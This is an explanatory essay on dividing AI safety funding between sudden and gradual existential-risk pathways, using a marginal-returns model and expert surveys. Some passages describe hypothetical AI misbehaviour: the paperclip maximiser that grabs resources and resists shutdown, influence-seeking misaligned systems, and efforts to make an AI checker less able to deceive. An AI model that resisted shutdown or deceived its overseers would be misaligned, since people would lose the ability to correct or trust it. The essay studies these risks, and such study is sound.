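# Allocating AI safety resources under uncertainty about whether catastrophe would be sudden or gradual

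## What is being divided, and between which kinds of work?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of its researchers and funders concentrate on existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI might cause such a catastrophe suddenly, for instance if a system with goals its makers never intended seized control of critical infrastructure. It might also cause one gradually, through many smaller harms and losses of human influence, none of which would be catastrophic alone. The two dangers call for partly different work, and there is not enough money or skilled labour to do all of it.

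A foundation with $100 million to give away might receive two kinds of applications. Some applicants want to do alignment research, which looks for ways to make highly capable AI systems do what people intend. Others want to keep legislatures, employers and public agencies answerable to people while AI takes over the tasks that clerks, analysts and officials perform today. The foundation does not know whether a sudden or a gradual catastrophe is the greater danger. It could split the money evenly, back one side, or spend some of it on finding out more. To compare those options, it first needs to know which work belongs on each side, and the two kinds of work are less separate than they look.

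### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew a distinction between two types of risk that several later writers have adopted. Her decisive hypothesis concerns "abrupt large-scale events" that either wipe out humanity or irreversibly reduce its potential. She ties this hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. Her standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, factories and energy because they help it make more paperclips, and it resists shutdown for the same reason. Every gain in resources makes it harder to stop.

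On the accumulative hypothesis, AI produces "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have made reasoned public argument close to impossible, mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and criminals hack into people's homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, having already been destabilised by AI trading. Riots follow, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

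Kasirzadeh distinguishes the decisive and accumulative pathways by the source of the disturbance, how it spreads, and how the catastrophe develops. In the decisive pathway, a single superintelligence quickly affects practically every part of the global system, and the catastrophe accelerates in one direction from the start. In the accumulative pathway, the disturbance comes from many separate AI systems, each with local effects. These effects travel along particular routes, such as from the labour market into politics, and the resulting disruptions interact and gradually erode resilience, possibly with partial recoveries.

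Kasirzadeh argues against a view that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has stated plainly. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and sets aside "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He says a true existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh replies that this framing overlooks a whole class of causes. She grants that Ord has elsewhere contrasted the sudden onset of nuclear war with the slow onset of climate change, but objects that nobody had applied this contrast to AI.

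The disagreement affects what a funder should target, even though the accumulative scenario also ends with a sudden event. Treating the blackout as Ord's decisive moment would direct funding to the wrong problem. The same attack on a society with working institutions and some remaining trust would cause a terrible year, and probably no more than that. It ends civilisation because of the damage done over the preceding decade. A workable test is whether humanity would have survived the final event without that earlier damage. If so, the catastrophe was accumulative, even if the final event was sudden and dramatic.

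Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes the same point with two more familiar examples. She treats nuclear war as a decisive risk because a few people with central control over the weapons could start it deliberately. Her example of an accumulating risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks let their cash reserves run down. Nothing appeared to be wrong because they could cover any shortfall by borrowing from one another, until they reached a tipping point.

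### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known accumulative scenario, which differs from Kasirzadeh's, comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present partly because people vote, buy and choose, but also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it absent, and it would end if AI became more competitive than humans in almost every role. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that kept people involved in decisions would lose ground to those that did not, and the winners could use their money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement. No AI system would have to seek power or conspire with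 others for this to happen. Eventually humans could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to feed themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe. They add that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent it.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, weakened systems break down after a trigger, whereas gradual disempowerment requires neither a trigger nor a breakdown. The economy may grow faster than ever and the state may function very well, but no longer for the benefit of the people living there. This difference affects which work to fund, because hardening power grids and rebuilding trust in public information would help a great deal against the 2040 collapse, but sturdier grids would do almost nothing for people a thriving economy no longer needs.

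Other writers tend not to distinguish the two accounts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a taxonomy from 2025, describes "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, as weakening that continues until a critical event, and then illustrates it with displaced workers who can no longer afford to live. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also groups the two accounts together and criticises both for leaving out people's resistance, which is relevant to how likely either outcome is.

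A single broad label is still defensible because, on both accounts, a funder should look at slow damage to institutions instead of a single runaway system. In this broad sense, accumulative risk is the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions or losses of influence that build up over time, while decisive risk is the risk that it causes one through a single abrupt, large-scale event. But the broad label covers two problems, collapse and disempowerment, whose remedies only partly overlap.

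### The speed of AI progress is a separate matter

A gradual catastrophe could follow from fast AI progress as well as slow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, to imagine big breakthroughs in alignment around 2028, in a world that already has AI at or above human level. Duvenaud answered that people could still lose control. They would become unemployable, then lose their hold on governments that no longer need them, while machines produced more and more of the culture. Competition would drive this even if everybody were fond of humans, since putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to look irresponsible. AI progress in this scenario is about as fast as anyone forecasts, but people lose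 their influence gradually.

Decades of slow progress could also end in a sudden catastrophe. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to build a slightly more advanced system may add very little to the chance of extinction, while all the decisions together add a lot. A funder who expects very capable AI within a few years therefore has a reason to hurry, but not yet a reason to prefer work on decisive risk.

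### Sorting the projects

Alignment research is the standard example of work on decisive risk. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) funds it through the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications and has £27 million in total, so the foundation with $100 million could outspend it several times over. One grantee is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford also received a grant, to test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.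 If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce and steer the run away from misaligned ones.

Work on accumulative risk looks quite different. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing from central banks, which have used stress tests since the last big financial crisis to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks. Comparable tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI still need to be developed. To counter disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues want research to estimate how much influence people have already lost, and efforts to protect what remains. Work on AI and public institutions is already under way. The European AI & Society Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes 15 new accountability projects in 13 countries, with grants of up to €200,000, on issues such as workers' rights and the AI-enabled profiling of black and migrant communities.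 The University of Virginia's DTD Lab, which studies democracy and digital technology, is funding five faculty projects in 2026–27.

Whether those last two belong on the list is debatable. They address harms and pressures that exist today, and a person can support them without believing that AI threatens human survival. On Kasirzadeh's account, this doesn't disqualify them, because ordinary social harms are what accumulates. A stricter funder would count only projects that target how these harms compound, and would find far less money on this side.

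Shared work lowers the risk of both sudden and gradual catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. Researchers worried about social harms wanted models whose decisions people could inspect, and researchers worried about superintelligence now pursue a later form of that idea, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a network. Testing facilities may also be shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss of control, the assessment of AI's downstream impact, and secure infrastructure for evaluations under one heading. That infrastructure could serve either kind of assessment. Alignment may also be partly shared. Duvenaud calls AI advisers that are truly on their users' side the biggest reason for hope about disempowerment, though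 he doubts that good advice is enough when people cannot coordinate, or when governments keep the fully loyal systems for themselves.

Some projects are hard to classify as work on either sudden or gradual catastrophe. AISI funds the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who with colleagues are applying mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and information, to AI. They model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what changes when designers can make a system deliberately forget. They also aim to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI. AISI classifies this work as alignment and control. The results could help a laboratory restrain one dangerous system, or help a regulator stop thousands of harmless-looking ones from displacing people from decisions, and at this stage nobody can know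 which use will matter more.

A scenario can also be partly gradual and partly sudden. Duvenaud thinks the most likely one is a period of gradual disempowerment, perhaps until machines run much of the military, followed by a faster loss of power such as a coup. A project that keeps human officers and civil servants in positions of real authority would act on the gradual stage and thereby prevent the sudden one. It seems best to classify such a project by the stage it acts on, here the gradual loss of influence, and to count its effect on both risks.

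### "Equal attention"

Kasirzadeh writes that research on how superintelligence might fail remains important, but that "equal attention" should go to understanding how social risks compound into existential threats. She reasons that research limited to decisive scenarios would miss dangers that build up through interactions. She also sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

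Her paper does not support the word "equal" with a calculation. It gives no probabilities for the two pathways and does not estimate what work on either would cost or achieve. Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves probabilistic treatments of the risk to other work, and she lists methods for calculating how small risks combine among the problems still to solve. That is reasonable in a paper meant to establish that a second pathway exists, but it leaves the foundation without an instruction it can follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that the foundation has $100 million to give, and other funders already spend $300 million on decisive risk and $100 million on accumulative risk. Splitting the new money equally would give each $50 million. Bringing the totals as close to equal as possible would mean giving all $100 million to accumulative work, which would still be $100 million behind. Kasirzadeh is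 writing about understanding how risks compound, so she might be satisfied with a research programme that costs much less than either amount.

Her argument does give the foundation good reason to spend some money on accumulative risk. But even if the two catastrophes were equally likely and equally bad, that would not justify an even split, because the next $10 million might reduce one risk twice as much as the other. In that case, the foundation should spend it on the risk it would reduce more.

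## How can the best split be calculated?

For each kind of work, the foundation needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how much of that likelihood its money would remove. Write D for the money that goes to decisive risk and A for the money that goes to accumulative risk. Let p be the chance of a decisive catastrophe if nobody spent anything to prevent one, and f(D) the share of that chance that D dollars remove. Let q and g(A) stand for the same two quantities on the accumulative side. The total reduction in risk is

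p × f(D) + q × g(A)

If p is 20 per cent and the money removes a quarter of it, decisive work contributes 5 percentage points to the total. The sum weights the two catastrophes equally, as if they were equally bad, but a funder who thinks one is worse can give its term more weight. The sum is also approximate, because avoiding one catastrophe doesn't rule out the other.

With a fixed budget, every dollar added to one side comes off the other. If a dollar now going to decisive work would do more good on the accumulative side, the foundation should move it, then ask the same about the dollar after that. It should stop when the next dollar would do equal good on both sides:

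p × f′(D) = q × g′(A)

Here f′(D) is the extra share of decisive risk that one more dollar removes, so p × f′(D) is the marginal value of decisive work. A good track record can be a poor guide to this value. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of the charity Malaria Consortium, which first sends treatments to the regions with the most malaria and the least medicine. As it raises more money, it moves to regions with less malaria, where the same sum saves fewer lives. The stopping rule depends on diminishing returns of this kind.

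### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody has measured f′(D) for alignment research. A common workaround is to break marginal value into three factors that are easier to guess. The funder Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version. Scale is how good it would be to solve the whole problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many resources the problem already receives. As ratios, the three are:

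- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million increases spending by 10 per cent in a field that spends $10 million, but by only 0.1 per cent in one that spends $1 billion.

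Critics of the framework object that this cancellation makes neglectedness redundant. On a graph of progress against money spent, past spending shows where a field now stands, but the funder wants to know how steep the curve is at that point. Low past spending favours a field only if the curve flattens as spending rises. If a town pays a contractor by the tonne to clear a rubbish heap, for example, the last tonne costs as much as the first, however much of the heap others have already paid to remove. The ratios also fail for a problem that nobody works on, because any spending is then an infinite percentage increase.

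The critics are right that anyone who can estimate the slope directly should do that and skip the three factors. But most people would find it easier to guess what doubling the alignment budget would achieve than what another $1,000 would, and this is reason enough to keep the factors separate. The criticism is still useful as a warning against counting low spending twice, once as neglectedness and again as a reason to think that easy wins remain and tractability must be high.

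How a problem is defined can also distort the result. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Suppose an analyst measures the scale of accumulative risk by all the damage AI might do to institutions, but counts only the spending on the few projects that study how such damage compounds. Accumulative work will then look far more neglected than it is, because courts, regulators and unions already do some of it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending, but then lowers the tractability score, since doubling a small direct budget adds little to a large indirect effort.

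### Logarithmic returns and the ideal share

The three factors determine how much good the next dollar does. To split a whole budget well, the foundation also needs to know how quickly returns diminish on each side. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that every doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar does a tenth as much good at the higher level.

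Let s be the share of decisive risk that each doubling removes, and t the same for accumulative risk. Then f(D) equals s × log₂(D) plus a constant, and its slope is s ÷ (D × ln 2). The slope of g(A) is t ÷ (A × ln 2). Setting the two marginal values equal cancels the ln 2 and gives

D ÷ A = (p × s) ÷ (q × t)

Each pathway's ideal share of the money is therefore proportional to its probability multiplied by its tractability. The size of the budget drops out.

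As an invented example, suppose the chance of a decisive catastrophe is 20 per cent and the chance of an accumulative one is 10 per cent. If the two are equally tractable, decisive work should get two thirds of the money and accumulative work one third. If decisive work is four times as tractable, the ratio changes from 20 to 10 to 80 to 10, and the ideal shares are 8/9 and 1/9.

Even if a funder accepts the second pair of shares, how much of her money accumulative work deserves depends on what everybody else is spending. Suppose the field now spends $95 million on decisive risk and $5 million on accumulative risk. The next dollar's value is proportional to 20 × 4 ÷ 95, or about 0.84, on the decisive side and to 10 × 1 ÷ 5, or 2, on the accumulative side. The next dollar therefore does about 2.4 times as much good on accumulative risk, even though that risk is half as probable and a quarter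 as tractable. The table keeps these probabilities and current spending fixed and varies only the tractability of decisive work.

| Tractability of decisive work, relative to accumulative | Ideal split (decisive to accumulative) | Where the next dollar does more good at 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 to 33 | Accumulative, by 9.5 times |
| 4 times | 89 to 11 | Accumulative, by 2.4 times |
| 9.5 times | 95 to 5 | No difference |
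| 20 times | 98 to 2 | Decisive, by 2.1 times |

The advantage in the second row disappears once accumulative spending rises from $5 million to about $11.9 million. Beyond that point, donors should split further money 8 to 1 in favour of decisive work. A donor with $5 million should therefore give all of it to accumulative work, while a donor with $100 million should give about $17 million to accumulative work and the other $83 million to decisive work. The two donors agree on every probability and tractability, although their giving would suggest that they hold opposite views.

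A funder's own split can be the reverse of the split it wants for the field. The foundation in the earlier example has $100 million, and others already spend $300 million on decisive risk and $100 million on accumulative risk. With equal tractability, the ideal division of the combined $500 million is about $333 million for decisive work and $167 million for accumulative work. To reach that division, the foundation should give $33 million to decisive work and $67 million to accumulative work. If decisive work is four times as tractable, the ideal total for accumulative work is only $56 million. Others already spend more than that, so the foundation should give accumulative work nothing.

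Funders who act on the same calculation without talking to each other can overshoot. If ten funders notice the 2.4-fold advantage and each give $6.9 million to close the gap, spending on accumulative risk rises to $74 million, and the next dollar would do about six times as much good if spent on decisive risk. For this reason, 80,000 Hours suggests that a group work out the ideal allocation and which way to move, instead of having each member look for the single most pressing problem.

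The roughness of the inputs also makes a factor of 2.4 less conclusive. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, and it regards a gap of three points or less as a close call. A 2.4-fold advantage is about three quarters of a point on that scale. The advantage would have disappeared if the chance of an accumulative catastrophe had been 4 per cent instead of 10.

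The harm from a wrong split also varies a good deal. Suppose each doubling of spending removes 10 per cent of decisive risk and 2.5 per cent of accumulative risk. Moving the field's $100 million from 95–5 to the ideal 89–11 would then lower total risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. If each doubling removed 10 per cent of both risks, moving from 95–5 to 67–33 would lower the total by about 1.7 points. A funder in this position gains much more from a better estimate of tractability than from calculating the ideal share to the nearest percentage point.

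### Are returns really logarithmic?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns in a field with many separate problems. Suppose the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many costing $1 million to solve as $10 million or $100 million, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and brings the same benefit. Returns are still roughly logarithmic if researchers know nothing about the problems' difficulty and work on all of them at once, but they diminish more slowly. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5 per cent harder than the last, doubling the resources spent from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, rather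 than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give.

Some evidence from outside the theory supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites new drug approvals in the United States, which have continued at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. He concedes that this may have other causes. He also excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the next biggest. Alignment could be such a field if a single method made highly capable systems safe.

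The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, and both kinds of work considered here are young. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new fields it grew with the square root. Counting contributors may be a poor measure of progress, as Cotton-Barratt says, but the square root is worth trying because it changes the calculated split.

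Under square-root returns, quadrupling spending doubles the result, and the ideal spending ratio is the square of the ratio under logarithmic returns. With equal tractability, the 67–33 split becomes 80–20. If, at equal budgets, the next dollar removes four times as large a share of decisive risk as of accumulative risk, the 89–11 split becomes roughly 98–2. In that case, at current spending of 95 to 5, the next dollar does about 1.8 times as much good on decisive risk as on accumulative risk, whereas under logarithmic returns it does 2.4 times as much good on accumulative risk.

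A funder making a small grant can estimate what a 10 per cent increase in today's budgets would achieve against sudden and gradual catastrophe, multiply each estimate by the probability of that type, and divide by current spending on it. This gives the right comparison whatever the curve looks like at higher spending, so the funder does not have to choose between the curves. A foundation large enough to shift the whole field still has to choose one.

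### How much to spend in total

The economist Charles Jones (2025) uses related reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate how much society should spend on AI risk in total. He imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending, the ratio of risk-reduction spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of that spending multiplied by the size of the risk and the value of the life that would be lost.

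Jones starts with a simple calculation using deliberately low figures. He assumes that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, which follows from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a life. Multiplying these gives 1.8 per cent. In the baseline of his full model, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the average was 8.1 per cent. About a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These estimates all exclude the value of future generations.

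Even the low end of Jones's recommended range, 1 per cent of US GDP, is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches (Gilson, 2026). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different method and reach a similar order of magnitude. They find that a benevolent planner who put the risk at only 1 per cent would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid it. This assumes that the payment would make a good outcome certain, so it measures what safety would be worth to people but doesn't show how much safety money can buy.

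These results concern the size of the budget, not how to split it. Jones has a single term for the risk, so a dollar for alignment and a dollar for keeping public agencies accountable enter his equation in the same way. According to Gilson, the two dangers Jones has in mind are an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, both abrupt. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks about existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. This is a real gap, because Jones counts the loss in lives, and a permanent loss of human influence that left everyone alive would add nothing to his total. Filling it would require a second term with its own probability and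 loss, as in the sum at the start of this section.

Jones's returns curve is still useful for calculating the split, because it can allow one side to get nothing. He assumes that each further dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining removable risk, so the first dollar on either side has a finite value and may be better spent on the other. Under logarithmic returns, the first dollar is so valuable that neither side should ever get nothing.

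Suppose the probabilities are again 20 and 10 per cent, all the risk on both sides is removable, and every $100 million spent on one side halves its remaining risk. The first $100 million should go entirely to decisive work, which brings that risk down from 20 per cent to 10. The two risks are then equal, and any further money should be divided evenly. A field with $300 million should split it 200 to 100, and a field with $1 billion should split it 550 to 450. The ideal share for accumulative work can therefore rise from nothing to nearly half as the total budget grows, whereas under logarithmic returns the budget made no difference to the ideal share.

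### When equal marginal returns mislead

All these curves are smooth, and each dollar achieves less than the one before. But some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose the foundation has $20 million left, and a programme to stress-test social institutions needs $15 million before it produces anything useful. Once complete, it would lower total risk by 0.27 percentage points. Four successive alignment grants of $5 million each would lower it by 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 points. These figures are also invented.

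Splitting the money evenly achieves 0.22 points, all from alignment, because $10 million is not enough to get the programme running. Putting everything into alignment achieves 0.36, and funding the whole programme plus one alignment grant achieves 0.39. A funder who tested one dollar at a time would never find the 0.39 option, because the programme's first dollar achieves nothing. If the programme cost $20 million instead of $15 million, the right amount to spend on it would be zero. With start-up costs like these, the foundation has to compare complete plans.

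Increasing returns are a more serious problem for the rule. If results grow with the square of spending, so that twice the money achieves four times as much, then with the 20 and 10 per cent probabilities the marginal values are equal when decisive work gets one third of the budget and accumulative work two thirds. This is the worst possible split, removing only a third as much risk as spending everything on decisive work. Under increasing returns, the funder should spend the whole budget on one kind of work.

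80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in broad areas, but thinks returns can increase within organisations and on issues with fewer than 100 people working on them. A very small field may therefore need a large initial commitment before the logarithmic formula is useful. This is uncertain, though, because the first few people in a field also learn whether the problem is solvable, which can make their work more valuable than later work.

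Uncertainty about how much work a problem will take weakens the case for concentrating resources, even when the work pays off only if somebody finishes it. Half of a proof that a system is safe may protect nobody, but extra money still raises the chance of finishing the proof. Cotton-Barratt argues that when the difficulty of a problem is unknown, the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

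To see why, imagine that a field has spent $1 billion on an alignment problem without solving it, and that the total cost of a solution could be anywhere between $1 billion and $100 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Another $100 million then has about a 2 per cent chance of finishing the job. If the cost could run as high as $10 trillion, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A funder who took a single best guess of $1.05 billion would think the grant was certain to succeed, and one who guessed $5 billion would think it worthless. Both would be wrong because they ignored the uncertainty about the cost. But when the cost is well known, as it usually is for a building or a computing cluster, there is a threshold, and the foundation should pay for the whole project or none of it.

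Uncertainty about whether anyone can still change the outcome also affects f and g. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a city bill, each with about even odds. In the first city, council members are undecided and will listen to constituents. In the second, the mayor has probably already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner does not know which side the mayor has taken. Campaigning achieves much less in the second city. Forethought concludes that the possibility of an already settled outcome similarly lowers the value of work on making the future go well, by a real but modest amount.

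The same applies to p and q. A 20 per cent chance of decisive catastrophe could mean that every plausible future is somewhat dangerous and more research would help in all of them. It could also mean that catastrophe is unavoidable in one future in five. If a funder raises her estimate of p only because she now thinks catastrophe is unavoidable in more futures, f falls in proportion, and she has no reason to move money towards decisive work.

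## How likely is each kind of catastrophe, and how bad would it be?

Under logarithmic returns, the ideal split depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on their total. A funder who puts all existential risk from AI at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 80 per cent should divide a budget in the same way if both think that two thirds of the risk is decisive and agree on tractability. This helps because experts disagree widely about the total, although hardly anybody publishes the ratio. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with fellow AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

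### What the published figures measure

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is broader than extinction and could include a future where people live comfortably. Most of his argument concerns gradual disempowerment, but he does not break the figure down by pathway, so the foundation cannot use it as the probability of a gradual catastrophe.

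*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026), by an anonymous grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money, comes closer to a breakdown. The grantmaker puts the combined existential risk from engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and cyberattacks in the low tens of per cent, and thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like the current level of alignment theory. The second estimate assumes that somebody builds such a system, which the grantmaker considers the default outcome. If "default" means a 60 per cent chance, the decisive risk is close to 60 per cent. The accumulative risk must be well below the low tens, since pathogens and weapons could also kill abruptly. But the grantmaker's list leaves out people losing influence to AI systems that work as intended, which is the main scenario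 in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

80,000 Hours declines to give a figure for that scenario. It says it is very uncertain, partly because the possibilities are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. Kasirzadeh gives no figure either. She says that nothing inherent makes the accumulative hypothesis less plausible, but this is not evidence that the two hypotheses are equally likely.

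Kasirzadeh does answer one argument for ranking them, which is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects, so there is no reason to expect an AI-driven collapse to be different. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread globally, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

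### What surveys have asked

The survey that comes closest to asking for the ratio dates from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

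- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence
- AI makes possible a war that would not otherwise have happened
- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The third scenario is the closest to gradual disempowerment. The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. The five medians were similar, but individual answers varied widely. For the single hostile system, a quarter of respondents answered 5 per cent or less and a quarter answered 20 per cent or more, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence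 was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These medians can't be added up to give a ratio, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median of respondents' totals. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and their medians sum to at most 37.5 per cent, yet the median respondent's total for the three was 50 per cent. The answers are also old, and when Clarke and colleagues published, most of the scenarios other than the single hostile system had been prominent for only about four years.

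A much larger survey from 2023 can't be used to estimate the ratio, because its question combined the two pathways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the likelihood that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". More than two years later, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version before the event began and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, and polls of people who work on the problem call for the same caution.

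Two more recent surveys do separate some of the risks, at a lower threshold of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Experts saw each other's ratings and reasons, could revise their own, and estimated severity only for risks within their expertise. Assuming no new precautions, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and the centralisation of power an 18 per cent chance. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 17 to 26 per cent and 12 to 25 per cent.

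Those two risks don't correspond neatly to the decisive and accumulative pathways, so the result doesn't show near parity between the pathways. Power can centralise overnight, in a coup, as well as gradually. More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, was also enough to count as a catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass the financial threshold without bringing humanity any closer to its end.

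The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a higher threshold for catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. This measure excludes losses of influence that kill nobody or that kill people over several decades. The institute's question closest to the accumulative pathway was about democracy. Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies today, and the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. That would be a grave loss, but countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before.

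These surveys don't establish how likely decisive risk is relative to accumulative risk. A funder could believe that decisive risk is three times as likely, or that the two are equally likely, without contradicting any of the surveys. Funders therefore have to rely more on arguments about how each scenario would unfold.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because their feedback loops all run in one direction. In Kasirzadeh's account and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts this. Historically, people have organised against technologies, regulated them and refused to use them. People also respond to what they expect. A public that believes AI will make it powerless may act long before that happens, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing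 their money.

This is a good reason to lower the probability of a smooth slide into powerlessness, but a weaker reason to lower the probability of ending up powerless, because resistance can provoke the outcome it opposes. Duvenaud imagines a country in which 30 or 40 per cent of people have no job and plenty of time to protest, with AI helping them to organise. A state that no longer needs their labour could then decide that letting them protest is too risky. Jedlička expects major social conflict and sudden breaks, so some of the probability he takes from the gradual pathway may belong to an abrupt one.

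### Davidson's challenge

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, is the most detailed challenge to the likelihood of gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and Duvenaud, three of the original paper's co-authors, replied to it. Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, finds the scenario convincing only if AI systems are misaligned or a few people end up with the power. He guesses that outcomes in which developers solve alignment but all humans still lose power are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

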